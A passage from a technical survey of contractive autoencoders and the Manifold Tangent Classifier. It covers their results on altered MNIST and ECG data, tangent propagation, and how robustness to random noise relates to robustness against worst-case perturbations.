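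The formula describes noise added to the input of a trained encoder. If the training images were clean, almost all of this noise lies in directions normal to the data manifold, where contraction has made the encoder's response small. Noise present in every training image is different because the autoencoder has to reconstruct it too. The main published results for CAEs on nuisance variation concern this second case.

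### Altered digits

Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues created altered MNIST digits for *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors* (2007). They wanted tasks harder than MNIST but easier than recognising toys in cluttered scenes. Some datasets contain randomly rotated digits, and others have random noise or pieces of other images in place of the black background. Each has 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 50,000 test images. The training and test images are altered in the same way, so the benchmark measures how well a classifier learns in the presence of nuisance variation, not how well one trained on clean digits copes with noise.

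Rifai and colleagues pretrained one or two CAE layers on each dataset and fine-tuned the network with labels. They compared the results with earlier figures for three-layer stacks of plain autoencoders, restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) and denoising autoencoders with masking noise. The table gives test error in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Digits | CAE, 2 layers | CAE, 1 layer | Denoising, 3 layers | RBM, 3 layers | Plain, 3 layers |
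|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.48 ± 0.14 | 2.83 ± 0.15 | 2.84 ± 0.15 | 3.11 ± 0.15 | 3.46 ± 0.16 |
| Rotated | 9.66 ± 0.26 | 11.59 ± 0.28 | 9.53 ± 0.26 | 10.30 ± 0.27 | 10.30 ± 0.27 |
| Random-noise background | 10.90 ± 0.27 | 13.57 ± 0.30 | 10.30 ± 0.27 | 6.73 ± 0.22 | 11.28 ± 0.28 |
| Image background | 15.50 ± 0.32 | 16.70 ± 0.33 | 16.68 ± 0.33 | 16.31 ± 0.32 | 23.00 ± 0.37 |
| Rotated, image background | 45.23 ± 0.44 | 48.10 ± 0.44 | 43.76 ± 0.43 | 47.39 ± 0.44 | 51.93 ± 0.44 |

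The two-layer CAE has the lowest error on image backgrounds, 0.81 percentage points below the RBM stack. On random-noise backgrounds, the RBM stack's error is more than 4 points lower than the CAE's, and on rotated digits with image backgrounds, the denoising stack's is about 1.5 points lower. In each comparison, the two models' error intervals don't overlap. However, the intervals are about as wide as the limited number of test images alone would make them, so they leave out variation between training runs.

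The two-layer CAE and the denoising stack perform equally well on digits that are only rotated. Rotation is a tangent direction that the encoder needs for reconstruction, so contraction should not be expected to remove it. Only fine-tuning with labels can train the classifier to ignore it.

Adding a second CAE layer lowers the error on every dataset. The largest relative drop is on the dataset with random-noise backgrounds, where the error falls from 13.57 to 10.90 percent. Rifai and colleagues also plotted contraction curves for stacked encoders. With two layers, the features contract more, and the contraction stays nearly constant over short and medium distances before it weakens. But the table has no two-layer plain autoencoder and no three-layer CAE, so the comparison with the other stacks mixes the effect of the penalty with differences in depth and tuning.

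### Noise that has to be reconstructed

Contractive autoencoders are designed to ignore noise but do poorly on noisy backgrounds. This is probably because the noise has a large variance in every pixel, so an autoencoder that ignored it would reconstruct its training images badly. That explanation is an inference from the training objective, as Rifai and colleagues did not measure how strongly their encoders responded to the background.

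In the linear example from the previous section, the encoder keeps only directions whose variance exceeds $\lambda/2$. If each background pixel takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, its variance is $1/12$, or about 0.083. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the cutoff is 0.05, so the encoder keeps all the noise directions, each with a gain of 0.4. On clean digits, the same penalty would remove most of these directions.

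A stronger penalty could still filter out the noise. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the cutoff rises to 0.1, above the noise variance. If we treat the noise as simply added to the digits, a direction in which the digits themselves have variance 1 would be kept with a gain of about 0.91. But the encoder would also lose every direction in which the digits' own variance is below 0.017, including any that help to tell two classes apart.

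The table gives indirect evidence that reconstruction is the problem, because contraction helps least against random noise, as that explanation predicts. Going from the plain stack to the two-layer CAE reduces the error by a third on image backgrounds but by only 3 percent on random noise, where the two confidence intervals overlap. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so most of the variance of an image background lies in a limited number of broad light and dark patterns. The encoder can therefore drop much of the fine texture, whereas independent noise has no such low-variance directions to drop.

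The RBM result fits too. An RBM models each pixel as random given the features, so it can treat independent noise as unexplained scatter without using features to represent it. An autoencoder uses the noisy image as both input and target, so copying the noise reduces its reconstruction error. A denoising autoencoder with masking noise cannot predict a hidden noise pixel from its neighbours, but copying the visible ones still reduces its reconstruction error. All three kinds of autoencoder stack have classification errors between 10.3 and 11.3 percent on this dataset, compared with 6.73 percent for the RBM. These are complete systems that differ in several ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

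Three recent papers support the general mechanism, though none tests a contractive autoencoder. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compares reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains a network to give matching features to two altered copies of an input without reconstructing the pixels. Its theoretical analysis favours reconstruction when the irrelevant noise is weak and joint embedding once the noise exceeds a threshold. In an experiment in *VJEPA* (2026), a variational autoencoder failed when the irrelevant part of the signal had a higher variance than the relevant part, because its objective rewarded modelling the noise. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) adds that the incentive to model noise is greatest when the decoder is expressive.

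Somebody who has recordings of the noise can avoid relying on variance to identify it. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) adds measured artifacts to the brain recordings used to train a speech decoder. If the artifacts have covariance $\Sigma$ and $J$ is the Jacobian of the decoder's output, this acts under squared error like a penalty proportional to

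$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}\big),$$

provided that the decoder is nearly linear along the artifact directions or already predicts almost correctly. With $\Sigma$ equal to the identity, the expression reduces to the squared Frobenius norm, which treats all directions alike. With measured noise, the penalty is largest where the artifacts are strongest, even if those directions also have the highest variance in the data. *TASER* (2026), another alternative to a uniform penalty, reports gains on corrupted images and heart recordings.

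### Heartbeats and noisy test images

In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in ECG Signals Using Denoising Autoencoders* (2025), Russo, Silvestri and Tibermacine compared contractive and denoising autoencoders on ECG5000, a collection of 5,000 heartbeats with 140 measurements each. They trained the networks only on normal heartbeats, assuming that the networks would then reconstruct abnormal ones badly. A network flagged a heartbeat as abnormal if its reconstruction error exceeded a threshold.

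The best network used fully connected layers to compress each heartbeat to 8 features. It classified 97.73 percent of test heartbeats correctly when trained by denoising, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. Accuracy was 95.69 percent with a contraction penalty of $\lambda = 0.0001$ instead, and 95.50 percent with both methods together. In a convolutional version, which applies the same small filters along the whole signal, accuracy was 94.94 percent with denoising and 94.51 percent with contraction. The contractive networks also took 10 to 15 times longer to train.

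All of these accuracies are probably too high, because the threshold depended on the reconstruction errors of abnormal heartbeats, and every abnormal heartbeat was in the test set. This affects both methods, so the comparison between them is more informative than the individual accuracies. Denoising did better on these recordings, but the experiment did not include a plain autoencoder, so it does not show whether contraction was better than no penalty. Russo and colleagues also added no noise at test time.

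They then trained a simple classifier to separate normal from abnormal heartbeats using only the 8 features. It was 93.10 percent accurate with the denoising features and 87.40 percent with the contractive ones. Its accuracy was 58 percent with features from the contractive convolutional network, because that encoder had collapsed and produced almost the same features for every heartbeat. The same network still detected anomalies with 94.51 percent accuracy, possibly because a decoder that always produces something close to an average normal heartbeat will have larger errors on abnormal ones. Good anomaly detection therefore does not show that an encoder has learned the directions in which the data vary.

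*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) studies classifiers rather than autoencoders. Its networks transform their features continuously, following a learned differential equation, and its penalties encourage the paths of nearby inputs to converge. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the penalties raised average accuracy on noisy test images by up to 34 percent compared with the same kind of network without a penalty. These penalties apply while the classifier learns from labels, whereas a CAE's penalty ends before fine-tuning, which can undo the contraction.

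### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. For a linear score of 784 pixels, the 28-fold gap between the effects of an attack and random noise of the same L-infinity size also appears when the two have the same L2 size. A linear classifier in $d$ dimensions decides by the sign of $w^{\top}x + b$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along $w$ changes the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$. A random perturbation of that length has an average squared effect of $\epsilon^2\|w\|^2/d$, so its typical effect is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. For a colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the factor is 388.

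The exact ratio depends on how many failures one tolerates, since some random perturbations point in a harmful direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 dimensions in which noise can be at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation if it may change the label 1 percent of the time. This bound is below 50, the square root of the dimension, partly because the worst 1 percent of random directions are more than twice as harmful as a typical one.

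Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the argument to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the data. They also considered an attacker who can perturb the input only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. This attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. Limiting the attacker to 1 percent of the dimensions therefore makes the necessary perturbation only about 10 times as long, which may still be too small to notice. In experiments with this limit and 1,000 images per network, the average measured length was 1.05 times the predicted length for a small network on MNIST and 1.04 times for VGG-19, a large network trained on ImageNet.

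Nuisance variation is not always as harmless as random noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, allowed the noise to have any covariance $\Sigma$, scaled so that its average squared length is 1. The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ then becomes

$$\frac{\|w\|}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|} .$$

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the factor is again $\sqrt{d}$. If it lies entirely along $w$, the factor is 1, and an accidental disturbance is about as damaging as an attack of the same size. In a test on 30,000 ImageNet images with noise that affected only the bright pixels, VGG-19 mostly behaved as if the noise were unrelated to its decisions, with factors between half and twice $\sqrt{d}$. The factor sometimes went above this range in images with many white pixels. The proposed explanation is that white pixels often belong to the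 background and so are not independent of what the classifier uses.

The same calculation applies to the features of a contractive encoder. A random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ typically moves them by $\epsilon\,\|J\|_F/\sqrt{d}$, while the worst perturbation of that length moves them by $\epsilon\,\sigma_1$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $J$. The CAE penalises the sum of all the squared singular values, of which $\sigma_1^2$ is only one term.

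Suppose an encoder starts with all 784 singular values equal to 1, and contraction sets 771 of them to zero but leaves the 13 tangent ones unchanged. The typical effect of random noise falls from $\epsilon$ to $0.13\,\epsilon$, because $\sqrt{13/784}$ is about 0.13, but the worst-case effect is still $\epsilon$. In practice contraction also shrinks the leading singular values somewhat, but the need to reconstruct the input limits how much. In the linear example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the encoder's response along a direction of variance 1 falls by only 2.5 percent. An attacker who can find the directions the encoder has kept can therefore change the features almost as much as before, even though random noise has only about an eighth of its former effect.

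## How the Manifold Tangent Classifier uses the learned directions

A contractive encoder still responds strongly to input changes along tangent directions, and so can any classifier that uses its features. The Manifold Tangent Classifier (MTC) extracts these directions from the encoder and, during fine-tuning, penalises changes in the classifier's output along them. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories used the same penalty in the early 1990s, nearly twenty years before the MTC, to train classifiers to ignore small shifts and rotations, but they had to specify those directions by hand.

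### Directions chosen by hand

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new image the label of the closest one. If it compares pixel values by Euclidean distance, a thick, slanted 9 can be closer to a thick, slanted 4 than to a thin, upright 9. *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (Simard, Le Cun and Denker, 1993) addressed this problem with the tangent distance, which allows both images to change slightly before the comparison.

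Let $s(x, \alpha)$ be the image $x$ rotated by an angle $\alpha$. The tangent vector for rotation is

$$t = \left.\frac{\partial s(x, \alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha = 0} \approx \frac{s(x, \alpha) - x}{\alpha},$$

so one can compute it by rotating the image a little, subtracting the original and dividing by the angle. Other transformations give other tangent vectors. If the columns of $T_x$ are the tangent vectors at $x$, the tangent distance between $x$ and $y$ is

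$$D(x, y) = \min_{a,\,b}\, \big\|(x + T_x a) - (y + T_y b)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ list how far each image moves along each of its tangents. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

Simard and colleagues used seven transformations: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of stretching, and a change of line thickness. On 2,007 digits from US mail, nearest-neighbour error was 5.9 percent with Euclidean distance and 2.6 percent with tangent distance. Two people who labelled the same difficult images had an error rate of 2.5 percent. Adding line thickness to the other transformations cut the error from 3.3 to 2.6 percent, so the choice of directions mattered a good deal. By their formula, comparing two 16 × 16 images with seven tangents each takes about 18,400 multiplications, against 256 for Euclidean distance. To reduce the computation, they calculated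 tangent distance only to the 100 stored images closest by Euclidean distance.

A tangent vector describes a small change, which for a sharp image can mean less than a pixel. Blurring the image first makes the approximation hold over longer distances. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) calls blurring the most important factor in making tangent distance work. In one of its examples, tangent distance still identified a 3 after a shift of 5 pixels, while Euclidean distance began to confuse it with other digits after 2. But too much blur closed the lower loop of a 5 and turned it into a 6.

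Tangent propagation applies the same idea to neural networks. In *Tangent Prop* (1992), Simard, Victorri and colleagues trained a network with output $o(x)$ to minimise

$$E + \mu \sum_{x} \sum_i \left\| \frac{\partial o}{\partial x}\, t_i(x) \right\|^2 ,$$

where $E$ is the usual training error, $t_i(x)$ is the tangent vector for transformation $i$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The product of the Jacobian and a tangent vector is the rate at which the output changes along that tangent. Computing it does not require the whole Jacobian. One feeds the tangent vector through a linearised copy of the network, at about the cost of one ordinary forward pass, and a backward pass then gives the gradient for the weights. The finished network classifies new images as fast as any other network of its size.

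Because derivatives are linear, if small horizontal and vertical shifts don't change a network's output, small diagonal shifts don't either. Six tangent vectors are enough to cover every small shift, rotation, scaling and shear of a flat image.

The obvious alternative is to train on distorted copies of each image, but this slows learning because the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds little information. In a small test, a network had to learn a function with three flat stretches. It needed 8,000 passes through the data with extra points on each stretch, but 1,300 with one point per stretch and a penalty on the slope there. Each pass also took less time, so training was about ten times faster overall.

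Both methods require someone to know which changes do not affect the label. Line thickness, for example, is useful for handwriting but does not apply to speech. The 1993 paper mentioned the possibility of learning the transformations from data, and the MTC does this.

### The training procedure

Rifai and colleagues train an MTC in three steps.

1. Train a stack of CAE+H layers (contractive autoencoders that also penalise changes in the Jacobian) without labels. Each layer learns from the features of the layer below.
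2. At every training example $x$, compute the Jacobian $J(x)$ of the top layer's features with respect to the input pixels. Take its singular value decomposition and store the leading $d_M$ input directions as a set $B_x$.
3. Add an output layer with one unit per class, and fine-tune the whole network with labels to minimise

$$\sum_x \Big( L_{\text{class}}(x) + \beta \sum_{u \in B_x} \left\| \frac{\partial o}{\partial x}(x)\, u \right\|^2 \Big),$$

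where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification error, measured by cross-entropy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tangent penalty.

For a stack of two sigmoid layers, the Jacobian in the second step is

$$J(x) = S_2 W_2 S_1 W_1 ,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are diagonal matrices of slopes $h_i(1 - h_i)$. The weights are the same for every image but the slopes are not, so each image gets its own tangents.

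In principle, $B_x$ contains every singular vector whose singular value exceeds a threshold, so different images can have different numbers of tangents. In the experiments, Rifai and colleagues used the same number $d_M$ for every image and chose it, together with the strength of the penalty, by cross-validation. For MNIST they used 15, which is close to the 7 to 13 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for the digits. But $d_M$ was chosen for classification accuracy, so it is not an estimate of dimension. A genuine tangent direction that did not help the classifier would have been a reason to choose a smaller $d_M$.

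Finding the leading singular vectors takes time proportional to $d_M \times d \times d_h$ per example, where $d$ is the number of pixels and $d_h$ the number of features. A forward pass through one layer takes time proportional to $d \times d_h$, so finding 15 tangents takes on the order of 15 times as long, but it is done only once per image. Storage is a greater problem, since 15 tangents of 784 numbers for each of 50,000 images make 588 million numbers. Hand-chosen tangents need no storage because a program can regenerate them from the image.

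The penalty also slows fine-tuning. With a separate forward and backward pass for each of 15 tangents, an update takes roughly 16 times as much computation as it would without the penalty. In 1998, Simard and colleagues suggested reducing the computation by using only one tangent per image and switching to another for the next image. They found that this also made learning converge faster than processing all the tangents together.

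The stored directions stay fixed during fine-tuning, although the encoder that produced them changes. This is reasonable if the directions describe the data, which do not change, but it means that fine-tuning cannot correct a direction the encoder got wrong.

### A two-weight example

Suppose the input $x = (2, 1)$ has a correct output of 1. The classifier is linear, with $o = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The only tangent direction is $u = (1, 0)$, so changing the first component should not affect the output.

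Many pairs of weights fit this example exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest pair, $w = (0.4, 0.2)$. The output then changes by 0.4 for each unit step along $u$. With the tangent penalty, training minimises

$$(2w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \beta w_1^2 .$$

For any positive $\beta$, the solution is $w = (0, 1)$, which fits the example and incurs no penalty. A step of 0.5 along $u$ now leaves the output at 1 instead of raising it to 1.2.

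Sensitivity along the normal direction $(0, 1)$ has risen from 0.2 to 1, because the classifier must still output 1 and can now use only the second component to do so. A step of 0.5 in that direction now raises the output to 1.5 instead of 1.1. The largest change in output per unit step in any direction is the length of $w$, which has grown from 0.45 to 1. An attacker who wants to move the output by 0.5 therefore needs a step of length 0.5, down from 1.12 before the penalty.

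With two weights and one example, the classifier has no other way to fit the data. A network with thousands of weights has many other ways, so a tangent penalty need not make it more sensitive in other directions. But the penalty doesn't prevent this, and test accuracy on clean images would not reveal it.

### Keeping a direction in the features but not in the output

The first step of the MTC trains the encoder to preserve the tangent directions because the decoder needs them to reconstruct the input. For an image of a 3, these directions include changes in slant, thickness and position. Such changes don't affect the label, so the last step trains the classifier to ignore them.

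The encoder could not have dropped slant from the beginning, because without labels it cannot distinguish slant from the variation that separates a 3 from an 8. If the encoder did ignore slant, slant would not appear among the leading singular vectors, and the tangent penalty could not include it.

A network can respond to a direction in its features and still ignore it in its output. Let $V$ be the weights of the output layer. Apart from the slope of the output units, a small step along $u$ changes the output by

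$$V J(x)\, u .$$

This can be zero even when the features change, provided that the change $J(x)u$ is at right angles to every row of $V$. For example, if slant raises one feature and lowers another by the same amount, an output that gives both features the same weight does not change with slant but still depends on their sum. Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder, so it can reduce $J(x)u$ itself.

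Under the manifold hypothesis for classification, a classifier whose output is flat along the manifolds can still distinguish classes by changing its output in the sparsely populated region between them. Near the training images, contraction flattens the features in the normal directions that lead into this region, but saturated sigmoid units can still switch further out. The MTC therefore relies on its output changing at the right place in a region where it has no labelled examples, and an off-manifold attack would push inputs into that region.

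### When the directions form an atlas

Rifai and colleagues describe the stored directions in the language of topology. A chart is a flat coordinate system for a small part of a manifold, and an atlas is a collection of charts, like the flat pages that together map a round Earth. In the MTC, the chart at a training image $x$ gives a nearby image $\tilde{x}$ one coordinate for each stored direction:

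$$\phi_x(\tilde{x}) = \big(v_1 \cdot (\tilde{x} - x),\; \dots,\; v_{d_M} \cdot (\tilde{x} - x)\big).$$

For the charts to form a proper atlas, the encoder must be smooth and invertible on the manifold around the training points. Sigmoid layers are always smooth. For a single sigmoid layer to be invertible, $W$ must not map the difference between two distinct inputs to zero. Under the paper's condition, every difference between two training examples is a weighted sum of the rows of $W$. Such a difference, if non-zero, cannot be at right angles to all the rows, so $W$ cannot map it to zero.

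This condition is weak, because with 2,000 features and 784 pixels even random weights almost always satisfy it. It guarantees that the features lose no information about differences between training images, but it does not determine which directions have the largest singular values. A chart with 15 coordinates describes the manifold correctly only if the tangent directions are among the 15 with the largest singular values, which depends on training. The charts must also fit together where they overlap, which the extra penalty in the CAE+H encourages.

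### Estimating tangents from neighbours

Local principal component analysis (local PCA) is a more direct way to find tangent directions. It takes the nearest neighbours of a training image, computes their differences from it, and finds the few directions that account for most of the variation. This works if there are enough neighbours and they are close enough for the manifold to be approximately flat around the image.

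Bengio and Monperrus (2005), in *Non-Local Manifold Tangent Learning*, list four reasons why this often fails: noise, curvature, high dimension, and many separate manifolds with few examples on each. The nearest neighbours differ from the image mainly by noise, while distant ones lie where the manifold has already curved away, so choosing neighbours to reduce one problem worsens the other. The curvature can be so strong that shifting a sharp image by a single pixel turns the tangent direction for shifts by almost a right angle, because the edges no longer overlap with the original ones. Each flat patch of a manifold needs at least as many examples as the manifold has dimensions, and the number of patches grows exponentially with the dimension.

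Their alternative is to train one network on the whole dataset to predict tangents. For each input $x$, the network outputs a matrix $F(x)$ whose rows are $d$ tangent vectors. It minimises

$$\sum_t \sum_{j \in N(t)} \min_w \frac{\big\| F(x_t)^{\top} w - (x_t - x_j) \big\|^2}{\|x_t - x_j\|^2} ,$$

where $N(t)$ is the set of near neighbours of example $t$ and $w$ gives the best position within the predicted tangent plane. The fraction is the squared sine of the angle between the plane and the direction to the neighbour, so it is 0 if the neighbour lies in the plane and 1 if it lies at right angles to it. The method still uses neighbours for training, but what the network learns from one part of the data can improve its predictions in another.

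One test used 40 short pieces of a sine curve, with four points on each. The average error was 0.25 for the network and 0.81 for local PCA, against 0.09 for the true tangents. Another used 1,000 MNIST digits, each with one slightly rotated copy. The errors were 0.43 for the network, 1.5 for local PCA and 0.27 for the tangent computed from the formula for rotation. The 1.5 is puzzling, because the fraction above cannot exceed 1 when $w$ is the best choice. The pictures are clearer evidence. Although the network was trained only on digits, following its predicted tangent in small steps rotated a letter M, whereas following the local PCA tangent did not.

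In *Non-Local Estimation of Manifold Structure*, Bengio, Monperrus and Larochelle then learned seven tangents from postal digits without artificial rotations. They chose seven because tangent distance had used seven transformations, and they trained a separate network for each digit class, so the method used labels. Following the learned tangents turned a slanted 8 upright and changed the shape of the loop in a 2.

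The MTC also learns from the whole dataset, but without comparing pairs of neighbours. In a single layer, every tangent is a weighted sum of the rows of $W$, which are learned from all the training images. The MTC can therefore compute tangents for a new image without searching for similar ones. The same weights then initialise the classifier, so one round of training without labels provides both the tangents and the classifier's initial weights. The drawback is that the CAE objective does not measure whether the leading singular vectors point towards neighbouring examples.

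Rifai and colleagues compared the CAE's tangents with those of local PCA only by eye. On CIFAR-10, they used the local PCA tangents to illustrate the limits of neighbour-based methods, while the CAE tangents seem to change parts of objects. For news articles, stored as word counts, the CAE tangents add or remove groups of related words. Rifai and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy the MTC would lose with tangents from local PCA or from a network like that of Bengio and Monperrus.

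### Accuracy with and without tangents

The main experiments vary the number of labelled MNIST images. The encoder learns from the full training set without labels, and fine-tuning uses only the labelled images. The network has one hidden layer when up to 3,000 labels are used, and two hidden layers of 2,000 units each when all the labels are used. "CAE alone" is the same pretrained network fine-tuned without the tangent penalty. The embedding network is an earlier method that trains each layer to give neighbouring inputs similar features. The table gives test error in percent.

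| Labelled images | Ordinary network | Convolutional network | Embedding network | CAE alone | MTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.81 | 22.98 | 16.86 | 13.47 | 12.03 |
| 600 | 11.44 | 7.68 | 5.97 | 6.30 | 5.13 |
| 1,000 | 10.70 | 6.45 | 5.73 | 4.77 | 3.64 |
| 3,000 | 6.04 | 3.35 | 3.59 | 3.22 | 2.57 |
| All | 1.60 | 0.95 | – | 1.04 | 0.81 |

The tangent penalty lowers the relative error in every row, by 11 percent with 100 labels and by 19 to 24 percent in the other rows. Pretraining accounts for more of the total improvement. With 100 labels, going from the ordinary network to the CAE reduces the error by 12.3 percentage points, and adding the tangent penalty reduces it by another 1.4. With all the labels, the reductions are 0.56 and 0.23 points. The figures for the ordinary network come from earlier papers, so this split is approximate, but the comparison between the CAE and the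 MTC is direct.

With all the labels, the MTC makes 81 errors on 10,000 test images and the CAE makes 104. If the two sets of errors were independent, this difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The two classifiers probably fail on many of the same images, which would make the difference more reliable. The improvement at all five training set sizes is more convincing evidence that the penalty helps.

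The lowest previous error on MNIST for methods that use no information about which pixels are next to each other was 0.95 percent. A basic convolutional network, which does use this information, had the same error. The MTC misclassified 14 fewer test images than either.

On Forest CoverType, where the task is to predict the type of forest from map data, a four-layer MTC trained on more than 500,000 examples had an error of 3.13 percent. The previous best was 3.46 percent, from a combination of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. There is no result for the same network without the tangent penalty, so the improvement may come from pretraining, depth or the tangent penalty.

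Rifai and colleagues also tested the tangents separately from the features, using nearest-neighbour classifiers with 1,000 labelled examples and 10,000 test examples. One classifier used Euclidean distance between raw inputs, and another used tangent distance between raw inputs, with the learned tangents. The others used Euclidean distance between CAE features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

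| What the classifier compares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Forest CoverType |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 86.9 | 25.4 | 70.2 |
| Raw inputs with tangents | 88.7 | 26.5 | 70.98 |
| CAE features, 1 layer | 90.55 | 25.1 | 69.54 |
| CAE features, 2 layers | 91.15 | – | 67.45 |

On MNIST, the learned tangents raise accuracy by 1.8 points, but the features from the same single layer raise it by 3.65 without tangents. Much of the MTC's advantage on digits therefore probably comes from the representation. On the other two datasets, the features do slightly worse than the raw inputs and the tangents do slightly better. These differences are only about one percentage point, but they suggest that the directions can be useful even when distances between features are not.

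The tangents improved accuracy in these tests, but they could do so without being correct. Rifai and colleagues add that most of the tangents they examined do not change the class of the example, so some may.

### Later tests and refinements

Takhanov, Abylkairov and Tezekbayev (2023), in *Autoencoders for a Manifold Learning Problem with a Jacobian Rank Constraint*, trained MTCs again on six datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Forest CoverType. They chose the tangent penalty's strength, $\beta$, on validation data, and the best value was always either 0.01 or 0. They conclude that the pretrained weights matter more than the penalty. A best value of 0 means that the penalty did not help on that dataset, but a value of 0.01 is hard to interpret by itself because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the inputs and outputs.

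This result is much less favourable than the 2011 one, though the experiments were not an exact repetition. The encoders were far smaller, with layers of 150 and 75 units in one experiment on photographs of house numbers. With CAE+H pretraining, the new MTC had an error of 3.8 percent on MNIST, nearly five times the original 0.81 percent. A small network may be unable to fit the labels while staying insensitive to the tangent directions. Simard and colleagues had warned in 1998 that tangent propagation does not help networks without enough capacity.

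Takhanov and colleagues also changed how the autoencoder learns its directions. The CAE's penalty shrinks the response to tangent directions along with the rest. They instead penalise only the singular values after the first $k$:

$$\sum_{i > k} \sigma_i^2 ,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ belong to the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction. The penalty is zero if the reconstruction responds to at most $k$ independent directions, and it leaves the strength of those $k$ responses free.

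A narrow layer of $k$ features would also limit the number of directions, but it would apply the same limit everywhere. Takhanov and colleagues give an example in which half the data lie on a line and the other half fill a rectangle. An autoencoder needs two features to reconstruct the rectangle, but with two it can reconstruct all the data while still responding to only one direction along the line. A penalty can allow more directions where reconstruction requires them.

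Training alternates between two steps. The first computes the Jacobian at a sample of training points and sets all but its $k$ largest singular values to zero. The second trains the network to reconstruct its inputs while keeping its Jacobian close to these simplified matrices. The singular value decomposition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of input dimensions, so the method scales poorly beyond about 3,000 dimensions.

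With this pretraining, the accuracy of the MTC rose from 96.2 to 98.2 percent on MNIST and from 60.6 to 73.6 percent on the house numbers, but only from 47.7 to 47.9 percent on CIFAR-10. Takhanov and colleagues take the gains as a sign of more accurate tangents. Given their own finding about $\beta$, better starting weights would be a simpler explanation, since a classifier trained with little or no tangent penalty can hardly benefit much from better tangents.

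Other researchers take the tangents from the decoder instead of the encoder. The method in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) encodes an image, varies one feature at a time, decodes the results and uses their main direction of variation as a tangent. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) describes the progression from hand-made tangents to the MTC and then to tangents from generative models.

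Newer methods have since beaten the MTC's records on MNIST. In 2015, Rasmus and colleagues introduced ladder networks, which learn to classify and to remove noise at the same time. Without using the layout of the pixels, these networks reached an error of 0.57 percent with all the labels. With only 100 labels, their error was 1.06 percent, compared with 12.03 percent for the MTC. Pretraining layer by layer also became much less useful. In their 2012 review, Bengio and colleagues reported that it added little or nothing when labelled data were plentiful and training lasted long enough.

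Neither the 2011 paper nor the later one by Takhanov and colleagues includes an adversarial test. There appears to be no published attack on an MTC, so any claim that it resists adversarial perturbations must rest on its design or on experiments with related methods.

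## When the learned directions change the label or cannot be estimated

The MTC's tangent penalty is based on the assumption that a small move along the data manifold leaves the class unchanged. This assumption is wrong where moving along a tangent direction changes the class. It can also hold at a training image and fail a short distance away, because a straight step along a tangent leaves a curved manifold. Some datasets also have too few examples, or the wrong kind, to define a manifold.

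### Tangent directions that carry the label

Rifai and colleagues assume only that labels are likely to be insensitive to most tangent directions, but their penalty gives every stored direction the same weight $\beta$.

Some people leave the two openings on the left of a handwritten 3 wide, and others almost close them. The width of the openings is therefore a direction of variation among 3s, and a good encoder should respond to it. But closing them completely turns the 3 into an 8.

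Suppose a classifier has two features, both equal to 1 for 3s and −1 for 8s in the training set. The feature $g$ measures how open the left side is, and $s$ measures how little ink the digit uses, since an 8 usually takes more ink than a 3. The output $o = w_g g + w_s s$ should be 1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8, and any two weights that add up to 1 achieve this. The pair with the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If someone closes the openings of a 3 with thin strokes, $g$ falls to −1 while $s$ stays at 1, and the output drops from 1 to 0, which is the boundary between the classes.

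With a tangent penalty along $g$, training minimises

$$(w_g + w_s - 1)^2 + \beta w_g^2 ,$$

and for any positive $\beta$ the solution is $w_g = 0$, $w_s = 1$. Closing the openings no longer changes the output, so the classifier labels the new 8 as a 3 with full confidence. Both classifiers are perfect on the training set, and ordinary test digits would hardly distinguish them.

### Excessive invariance

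Networks can ignore class-changing features even when trained without a tangent penalty. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an invertible network, whose input can be computed exactly from its output. For an image of $d$ numbers, the network outputs $d$ numbers. The classifier uses a few of these, one per class, as class scores and discards the rest.

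They combined the scores from one image with the discarded numbers from another and ran the network backwards. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the resulting image looked like the second image, even though it had exactly the same scores as the first. The network's ImageNet error was 29.5 percent, comparable to that of two standard designs, VGG-19 (28.7 percent) and ResNet-18 (30.4 percent). A search for images with matching scores produced the same failure in ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

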